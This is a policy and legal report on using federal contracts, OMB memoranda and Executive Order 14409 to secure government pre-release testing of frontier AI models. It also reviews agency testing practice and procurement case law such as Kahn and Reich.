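# Federal procurement and spending conditions as leverage for AI model testing

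## What pre-release testing is, and what the government now gets by asking

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them to the public and to government agencies. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. Several recent frontier models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software, and federal officials want to examine such models before customers get them. Pre-release testing is testing of a model by or for the government before its developer releases it to the public or to customers.

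No federal statute requires an AI company to allow pre-release testing of its models. The government has voluntary agreements with companies, and it also buys software and services and funds research. How much testing this spending can secure depends partly on how much companies already permit without payment.

### What a tester needs

A tester needs access to the model, which the developer can provide in several ways. It can run the model on its own machines and let the tester send prompts, or it can install a copy inside a government network. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) lists both among the possible meanings of "access" in current talks between developers and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and cyber agency. If the developer runs the model itself, it keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make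 the model work. But it may also see the tester's questions, which is awkward if they draw on classified knowledge.

Time matters as much, because testers have to adapt their tasks to the new model, run them enough times to trust the scores, and have specialists read the output. Finding a danger is of little use if the developer has no time to fix it before release.

A model on sale has safeguards that make it refuse many dangerous requests, so a poor test score may mean either that it can't do the task or only that it refuses to. For thorough tests, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), an announcement by NIST, the standards agency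 that houses CAISI. The version for sale also needs testing, to see whether users can get around its safeguards. Officials had that worry about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS. Some testers would also like access to a model's internals (the weights, or a record of what goes on inside the model as it answers) so they can look for behavior that no prompt has brought out. NIST's announcements of its agreements don't mention internals.

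Agency deployment testing differs from pre-release testing, though the same people may carry out both. An agency tests an AI system it is about to use, usually one already on the market, to see whether the system suits its staff, data and rules. In March 2026, for example, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), a central buying agency, to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies test and adopt AI. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, describes the arrangement in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

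Testing a model before a federal purchase can still happen after its public release. According to Defense One, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and made it available to federal customers through its government-authorized service in August. An agency that tested the model in August could avoid a bad purchase, but it would be too late to keep a dangerous model from the public, which had been using it for weeks.

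### Whom each instrument binds

The government can seek pre-release testing through four kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind and in what a refusal costs.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The company that signs, often without legal force | Nothing in law |
| Contract term | The company that signs, usually while the contract runs | A company that declines loses the sale; one that signs and then defaults risks termination and claims for money |
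| Grant condition | The recipient of the grant | No grant, or the government stops or recovers payments |
| Regulation | Every company of the kind it describes, supplier or not | Penalties or court orders |

Only a regulation can bind a company that does not want to deal with the government, and an agency needs statutory authority to issue one. Just Security made this point about licensing in June 2026, writing that the administration could not lawfully have set up a mandatory permit scheme for models without a new law or an existing statutory power, and that the president had not invoked such a power. A contract term falls between a regulation and a voluntary agreement. A company can decline the contract and lose whatever the business was worth, but once it signs, the government can enforce the term.

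The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the common rulebook for federal purchases, and agencies add supplements to it. An agency issues a solicitation to announce what it wants to buy and how it will judge the offers. The prime contractor is the company that signs the contract with the agency. A subcontractor supplies the prime contractor and has no contract of its own with the government. AI developers work in both roles because, as Tillipman notes, a frontier model may be part of an application or cloud service that another firm sells to the agency.

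### CAISI and its agreements

The present arrangements began on 29 August 2024, when NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the office that became CAISI in 2025. The institute would receive major new models from both companies "prior to and following their public release", and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. As Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), the memoranda were not legally binding, so a company could have stopped sending the models it had promised without breaking the law.

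On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new terms allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Some of these evaluators give CAISI regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

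NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It used the phrase "such evaluations" right after a sentence covering tests before release, tests after release and other research, so the figure doesn't show how many came early enough to affect a launch.

CAISI's work has since become harder to follow from outside. Later in May, a government web page about the new agreements disappeared, and the Commerce Department and the White House gave Reuters no immediate explanation, according to its report in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director,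 according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. Tillipman wrote two weeks later that CAISI's internal testing had continued.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected to the halt. In a letter that appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited its research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, research that American businesses could use to avoid unsafe products. The halt barely affects the government as a tester, because CAISI still gets the models and the results, but it deprives every other buyer of the findings.

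### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Nearly all of its text on testing is in Section 3.

In the order, Trump gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They are the Treasury secretary, the head of the Department of Defense (acting through the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). Official documents, including this order, have also called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025. A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is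 poor at cyberattacks would not qualify. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more generally.

The NSA director makes the decisive judgment after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others, but exactly what the director decides is less clear than most accounts suggest. The three officials are to "determine the threshold" at which a model deserves the label, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this gives the director power to set the threshold. Tillipman reads it as power to designate each model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, and objects that when one office both sets and applies a standard, nobody outside can catch its errors.

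A developer can get the label without asking for it. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The steps that follow are voluntary. A company may ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to one that does, and help select "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure.

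The government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the date on which the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press reports often shortened this to 30 days before public release, which can be a different date. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everybody on 1 April, the government's access can begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public launch. If the developer skips the partner stage and sells to everybody at once, the text doesn't say which date to count from. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that hands over its model two days ahead has still taken part.

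The order does not mention reduced safeguards or internals, and a company that takes part does not have to wait for the results. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that developers keep control of the release date and that the government has no veto.

Trump added in Section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This withholds an authority but leaves intact the powers agencies hold under other laws, so Defense One overstated it by calling it a prohibition. Tillipman and WilmerHale both foresaw that the framework's terms could move into government purchasing. Under Section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer that disputes its label has no remedy there.

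An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day window. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but canceled it hours before the start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window. According to Tillipman, the louder complaint about the draft was that reviews would slow American developers in their race with China. The other was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice, which the disclaimer is meant to address. Within days, OpenAI said it would comply, and Anthropic praised the order.

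### The August framework and the practice of summer 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), which carried the statement, also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

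Outsiders have had to infer from the order that the framework contains rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and some way of choosing trusted partners. Only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that a White House official gave no immediate information on what the tests measure or how the government will report results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions about it that outsiders could not answer, beginning with which models it covers.

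The White House told developers on 4 August that the program does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, as Nextgov reported in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This is a strange gap in a security measure, since a developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it. The same day, Cairncross argued for spreading American open models around the world and against a regulatory regime, which he thought would be obsolete within 48 hours. It is uncertain whether the program is running. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that his agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One could not confirm from his remarks that any company had begun supplying models through the program.

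By then the government had obtained more than the order provides for. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both off the market until the company and officials had strengthened the models' security. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, after telling the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a green light, and OpenAI released the model generally the next day. Google said on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

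*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The White House denies this. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The sequence is good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence of any one company's motives. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, which was also fighting the Department of Defense over contract terms. But developers have their own reasons to cooperate. One, as Tillipman observes, is that a working voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. Either way, officials already had export controls available when they asked, and that power is separate from procurement. The cooperation of summer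 2026 is therefore a poor measure of what purchasing power could achieve by itself.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Leaders of six technology companies made the latest voluntary commitment in a White House accord, which Trump shared on 29 September. According to *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026), each company accepts responsibility for the safety of its own technology and promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

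The outside assessment is the closest thing here to independent testing. It examines whether a company's safeguards work as intended, which is a narrower question than what a model could do if misused, and the commitment doesn't require the assessment to happen before release. None of the four layers gives CAISI or the NSA access to a model.

### The example clause

These arrangements give the government early access to many frontier models, on terms that the developers can drop. A contract could change those terms. Suppose an agency's next solicitation for AI services included a clause on pre-release testing, which could take one of two forms. The access version would require the supplier to give CAISI its next model 30 days before commercial release. The hold version would also bar the supplier from releasing the model until CAISI had finished its tests. The rest of the report considers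 both versions in light of the law, current federal practice and how much the business is worth to the companies.

The access version requires little that the signatories of CAISI's agreements do not already give, but it makes the 30 days a minimum and adds legal consequences for breaking the promise. The hold version gives the government control over the launch date. OpenAI conceded something close to this for GPT-5.6, but no published agreement or order requires it. The hold also has no time limit, so a product's launch is delayed if CAISI is short of staff.

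Even the simpler version would need to define "commercial release" carefully. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and to everybody on 9 July. If the preview counts as commercial release, CAISI should have had the model by 27 May. If only the general launch counts, the deadline would have been 9 June, and the partners could have been using the model for almost two weeks before the 30 days ran out.

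The words "next model" create a larger difficulty. A buyer normally inspects the goods it is paying for, as an agency does in deployment testing. Under the example clause, the agency pays for one model and CAISI tests another, which the agency has not ordered and may never use.

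## What the White House budget office makes agencies test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, already requires federal agencies to test the AI they use. It sets these requirements in memoranda, which bind agencies but not companies directly, so the rules apply to a vendor only through the terms of a solicitation or contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls the AI memoranda "intermediate instruments" that turn general principles into procedures officials can follow.

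The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI under President Biden in 2024, replaced them with two new ones in April 2025 and added another in December 2025. None of the five requires a company to submit a model to the government before release. One of the 2024 memoranda came closest, with a term on test results that OMB dropped in April 2025.

### The 2024 memoranda

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued on 28 March 2024, required agencies to apply a set of minimum practices to every "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" AI system by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. A system fell into either category only if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action.

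An agency had to test the system under conditions as close as possible to those in which it would be used. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the results showed that it would bring its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently controlled its risks. A reviewer not directly involved in developing the system then had to check the evidence, and the agency had to repeat the testing at least once a year. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to check whether the system performed differently across demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead of the AI.

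All of this concerned the agency's own use of AI. In a separate passage on purchasing, OMB encouraged agencies to demand more from sellers of generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". The Biden administration used that term for powerful general-purpose models that people could seriously misuse. Contracts could require adequate testing and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

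Six months later that encouragement became a requirement for some purchases. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, set special rules for general-purpose generative AI, such as a chatbot for a whole department's staff, that an agency buys for several of its units without knowing every use in advance. Contracts for these products had to make the vendor document its pre-deployment tests, the results of internal and external red-teaming, and what it had done about the problems found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask that the testing cover nine kinds of risk. Most were ordinary concerns for an employer, such as false answers and privacy, but the list also included information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

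An agency could accept documentation from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) as part of this evidence. A developer that had let the institute test a model under their voluntary agreement could therefore have used the results to help sell the model to the government. That would have rewarded cooperation without requiring it, since the vendor could also rely on other tests.

For most contracts, M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo's date. OMB rescinded it eleven days later, on 3 April.

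### High-impact AI under M-25-21

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and merged the two categories into one. AI is now "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
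- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

The wording is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. A use can also be high-impact when a human makes the final decision. (A footnote in the companion memorandum on purchasing uses the narrower wording "the primary basis", but refers back to M-25-21 for the meaning.) OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. An official who thinks a particular use does not fit the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer,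 a senior official whom every agency must appoint.

The high-impact label applies to a use of a model, so the same model can be high-impact in one office and not in another. An agency that uses a model to draft decisions on disability claims has to apply the minimum practices, but it normally doesn't have to when it uses the same model to summarize staff meetings. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes the design and transport of hazardous chemicals and biological agents, but this refers to an agency's own use of AI in such work. A model does not become high-impact because it could help a member of the public make a pathogen, which is the kind of danger CAISI tests for.

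There are seven minimum practices:

1. **Pre-deployment testing.** The agency tests the AI before using it and prepares plans to reduce the risks, based on the outcomes it expects in the real world.
2. **Impact assessment.** The agency records the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's suitability, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
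3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Tests and periodic human reviews look for harm and for changes in the system or its surroundings.
4. **Training.** The people who operate the AI learn to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** Somebody can intervene and is accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies.** People whom an AI-enabled decision affects can get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal.
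7. **Feedback.** End users and the public have a way to comment on the use.

Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, found that OMB's new list dropped the earlier duties to assess effects on equity, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and offer an opt-out. The testing duty also became looser. Under M-24-10, test results had to show that the AI would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control. M-25-21 requires tests and a plan but sets no comparable standard for the results, so much depends on the official who signs off on the risk. OMB kept a general rule that an agency must stop using AI whose risks it cannot properly mitigate.

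Agencies often cannot see a vendor's code, weights or data. OMB still requires them to test, but it does not require the vendor to provide that access. The agency must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Querying suits a buyer because it tests the product as the agency will actually use it, but it reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Developers often supply models to CAISI without those safeguards. Giving the vendor test data is an even weaker method, because the vendor sees the questions and runs the test.

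Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the seven practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The vendor may lose that business, but it can still sell the same model to everybody else.

The duty has several exceptions. A chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular application if the officer finds, after a written risk assessment, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. No one below the officer can make this decision. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, recertify it every year, and reassess it after significant changes. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons. Publication is the main outside check, because the agency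 that wants to use the system also grants the waiver.

Pilot projects are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration", which OMB does not define in numbers. The chief AI officer has to certify and track each one. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has the central role in Executive Order 14409. The whole memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

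### What contracts must secure under M-25-22

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, has the same date as M-25-21 and deals with purchasing. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date. It does not cover national security systems, intelligence agencies, most purchases for research, or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature. A word processor that suggests spelling corrections would normally be exempt, but one bought mainly for its AI would not.

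Before choosing a vendor, an agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let the agency keep monitoring performance, risks and effectiveness at regular intervals, such as every quarter. The agency must use test data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations. The data should resemble what the system will encounter in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

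Vendors "must provide the access and time necessary" for the agency to complete its evaluation. The agency can instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must watch closely and require enough detail for someone else to check or repeat the tests, if practicable. The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures and must not stop the agency from sharing those procedures or the results internally.

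This passage entitles the agency to evaluate the system it is buying, whereas the example clause concerns the supplier's next model, which may never be part of the contract. So it may not support that clause, even though a pre-release tester also needs access and time. A smaller difficulty is that the current text mentions only evaluation by agencies. The 2024 version expressly covered testing by others on the agency's behalf or under an agreement with it, which would have suited CAISI well. An agency could still name CAISI in its contract, but without that support from OMB.

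OMB's advice on updates comes closest to the hold version of the clause. It encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards "before deploying a new version" of a system, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. The 2024 advice covered only new versions deployed "in performance of an agency contract", but OMB dropped those words in 2025. OMB probably still meant only systems under contract, although the shorter sentence, taken alone, could cover a public launch. The surrounding text deals with systems under contract, and in the next paragraph OMB suggests advance notice of new features in those systems. An agency can therefore keep a new version out of its own offices until it passes, but the developer can sell that version to the public in the meantime.

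### Documents for language models under M-26-04

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy to follow two principles: be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and be ideologically neutral. On 11 December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) turned the order into instructions for buyers.

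Whenever an agency solicits offers for an LLM, it must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out how customers may use the product;
- model, system or data cards, the summaries in which developers describe their products;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

The cards matter most for testing. OMB notes that they often include benchmark scores, known risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the developer writes them, and M-26-04 does not specify which dangers the developer must have tested for. An agency may ask for more, including the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and any changes the vendor made to comply with non-federal regulations, such as those of a US state or a foreign country. These requests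 should concern actions directly relevant to the two principles, so the memorandum gives little help to an agency that wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks. OMB also advises agencies not to require sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

Merve Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. The minimum package includes no test by the agency, although M-25-22 still requires one where practicable. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before using an option to extend them.

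Still, M-26-04 is a more useful precedent for a pre-release testing term than the other memoranda in force, because it sets a purchasing condition for a whole class of models and backs it with the threat of termination. It covers every LLM that an agency buys, whatever the intended use, except models under a free open-source license. OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the General Services Administration's AI clause, the subject of a later section, grew out of that work. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

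The condition is weaker in practice when the vendor is not the developer. Agencies often buy models through resellers or firms that build them into larger products, and OMB acknowledges that what these firms can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller would have the same problem with the example clause, since it cannot give CAISI a model that its supplier has not yet released.

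### A benefits agency buys a chatbot

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions. A software firm offers one built on a commercial frontier model, which the firm accesses over the internet and the model's developer runs on its own machines. The dates below are invented, but the order of events follows from the memoranda and from how developers sell models.

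| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Developer, and CAISI if the developer has agreed | They test the new model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |
| March 2027 | Developer | It releases the model to the public |
| May 2027 | Agency | It decides whether the planned use is likely to be high-impact and issues a solicitation |
| June 2027 | Software firm | It offers the chatbot and supplies the model card and other documents |
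| July 2027 | Agency | It tries out the competing chatbots with its own questions |
| August 2027 | Agency and software firm | They sign a contract with terms on access, testing and monitoring |
| September and October 2027 | Agency | It tests the chosen chatbot and, if the use is high-impact, completes the impact assessment |
| November 2027 | Agency | It opens the chatbot to the public |
| Every quarter from then on | Agency | It tests again with questions that the firm has not seen |

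Whether the use is high-impact depends on what the chatbot does. If it only explains published rules, the agency may conclude that its answers are not a principal basis for any decision. If it screens benefit applications or recommends stopping a payment, OMB presumes the use is high-impact, and the agency must follow all seven practices or get a waiver.

In September the agency might ask the chatbot 400 questions from old cases with known answers, such as whether a part-time job ends a disability payment or which form a widow needs. The agency would check how often the chatbot is wrong, whether it invents rules, and whether it gives private information to the wrong person. These tests are sensible because a wrong answer could cost somebody several months of income. But they would not show whether the model is very good at finding flaws in banking software, and the model would already have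 been on the market for six months by the time of the tests.

The same thing happens when the developer releases a successor. If the contract requires notice, the software firm tells the agency before it switches the chatbot to the new model. The agency can then repeat its 400 questions and refuse the update if the answers get worse. If the change is large enough to make the earlier evaluation misleading, OMB calls it a "significant modification", and the agency must follow the reassessment procedures in its impact assessment. By the time the agency tests the successor, members of the public may have been using it since its launch.

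The duties in the memoranda thus fall on agencies, and most of the testing duties depend on how an agency uses a system. A developer can sell to the government for years without showing it an unreleased model. An agency may test a system before any wider release if a company builds it specially for that agency or gives government users an early preview, but these arrangements depend on the deal, and OMB requires neither.

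The memoranda could still encourage testing indirectly. If many agencies ask for evidence of testing, a developer has a reason to test early and have the documents ready when sales begin. M-24-18 might have had this effect, because it required red-teaming results for a large class of products. The current minimum is weaker, since a developer can meet it with the card it would have published anyway.

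### How well agencies can test

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives some idea of how agencies handle testing in practice. GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It also examined 13 AI acquisitions, involving 44 contracts and other agreements, across the same agencies except Commerce.

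Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST staff told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. All five agencies also did not have enough access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying a system that helps assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too little technical expertise.

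All five also had problems with contract terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. To meet its deadlines, it ordered the product through an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. The Department of Defense began Maven, a program that analyzes imagery to find potential targets, without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts, and they gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

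Agencies also failed to record what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage had difficulty telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined had a policy requiring staff to collect such lessons systematically. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to adopt one.

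GAO chose its cases for variety, so they don't establish how common these problems are across the government. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before both April 2025 memoranda. The review appeared ten days after the deadline for high-impact AI, but it covers the difficulties agencies had before the memoranda, not their compliance since. Its summary of M-25-22 also suggests that some of the duties are not firmly binding. GAO lists testing before award among the things that agencies are "encouraged" to do, although OMB wrote that they "must" do it to the greatest extent practicable.

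GSA has gone further than most of the agencies in the review. It runs the same performance tests on several companies' models on its USAi platform and repeats them over time. Officials told GAO they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. They also test models for reliability before awarding multiyear contracts. A careful buyer would run tests like these on products for sale, and USAi can spare other agencies some of the work.

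Under its March 2026 memorandum with GSA, CAISI will help GSA and its partners measure performance, security and functionality in the tasks that government staff do, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two offices also plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring performance after deployment. Deployment here means adoption by an agency, so a pre-deployment assessment may examine a model that has been public for months. The agreement shows that NIST has kept a role in federal purchasing, which Lee and colleagues had doubted in 2025 because the new memoranda, unlike the old ones, did not mention NIST.

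GAO's findings support having CAISI do the testing, as both versions of the example clause provide. A benefits agency that struggles to choose a chatbot is not equipped to test a frontier model for hacking skills. Even with CAISI testing the models, the agency would have to write the clause, define "commercial release" and notice when a supplier breaks its promise. NIST's announcement mentions no right for CAISI to receive models through GSA's contracts, so the agency would have to secure that right itself.

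## The legal authority to put a testing term in a federal contract

An agency that wants CAISI to test a supplier's next model must include that requirement in the contract. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, can negotiate many terms for a single purchase without asking anyone outside their agency. A president who wants the same term in every AI contract needs authority from Congress, and the appeals courts disagree about how much authority Congress has already given.

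### The buyer's freedom

The usual starting point is the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* Congress had required companies with larger federal supply contracts to pay at least the minimum wage prevailing in their area. When Frances Perkins, the secretary of labor, set that wage for the steel industry, several steelmakers sued because they thought she had drawn the areas too broadly. The Court held that they lacked standing to sue, reasoning that the government is as free as a private business to decide whom it buys from and on what terms.

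Government lawyers have relied on this reasoning ever since, but it supports less than it seems to. The steelmakers lost because they had no legal right a court could protect, and Congress has since let bidders challenge unlawful terms. Congress had also set the wage requirement itself, so the Court did not have to consider whether Perkins could have imposed it on her own authority.

Presidents who act without such a law usually cite the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act. The appeals court opinion in *State v. Su* (2024), reproduced on FindLaw, quotes the two relevant provisions. Section 101 states the Act's purpose, which is to provide "an economical and efficient system" for activities such as buying goods and services. Section 121(a) lets the president prescribe policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" the Act, as long as they are consistent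 with it.

Lawyers read these provisions together in two ways. Under the broad reading, the president may impose any contract term with a close enough connection, or nexus, to economy and efficiency in procurement. Under the narrow reading, the statement of purpose gives him no power, so the term must carry out some other provision of the Act.

### Kahn, Reich and the line between buying and regulating

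The broad reading comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, a 1979 decision of the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. President Carter had asked companies to keep wage and price increases within voluntary limits to slow inflation. He then ordered agencies not to give contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that ignored the limits. Labor unions sued, and the full court upheld the order. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" because the government would pay less if its contractors held prices down. The limits applied to a contractor's whole business, so *Kahn* is the best precedent for a clause that covers more than the goods the government is buying.

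*Kahn* also helps the government because it dealt with a disclaimer similar to the one in Trump's Executive Order 14409, which provides that its section on testing authorizes no mandatory licensing. Congress had provided that nothing in the law on wage and price monitoring authorized mandatory controls, and the unions argued that Carter's purchasing ban was in effect mandatory. The court answered that nobody has a right to a government contract. By the same reasoning, agencies could require testing in their contracts without contradicting Trump's disclaimer. But the majority also warned that its decision did not give the president unlimited authority.

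The same court applied the test generously in 2003, when it let President George W. Bush require contractors to post notices about employees' right not to join a union. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, asks whether a term is "reasonably related" to economy and efficiency, and it has ruled against the government on that standard. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), labor officials wanted an insurer to follow the affirmative action rules for contractors because it sold workers' compensation policies to contractors. The court found the connection between the insurer's hiring and the government's costs too remote. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a software firm is also one step away from the contract, but its case is weaker than the insurer's because the agency uses the model.

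A term can also fail because it conflicts with another statute. In 1995 President Clinton barred companies that permanently replaced lawful strikers from contracts worth more than $100,000. He argued that long strikes and inexperienced replacements led to poor work. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the DC Circuit struck down the order because federal labor law allows employers to hire permanent replacements. It did not decide whether the order passed the nexus test. The court rejected the government's argument that it was only acting as a buyer, noting that contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people and that the order would change labor relations at all those companies.

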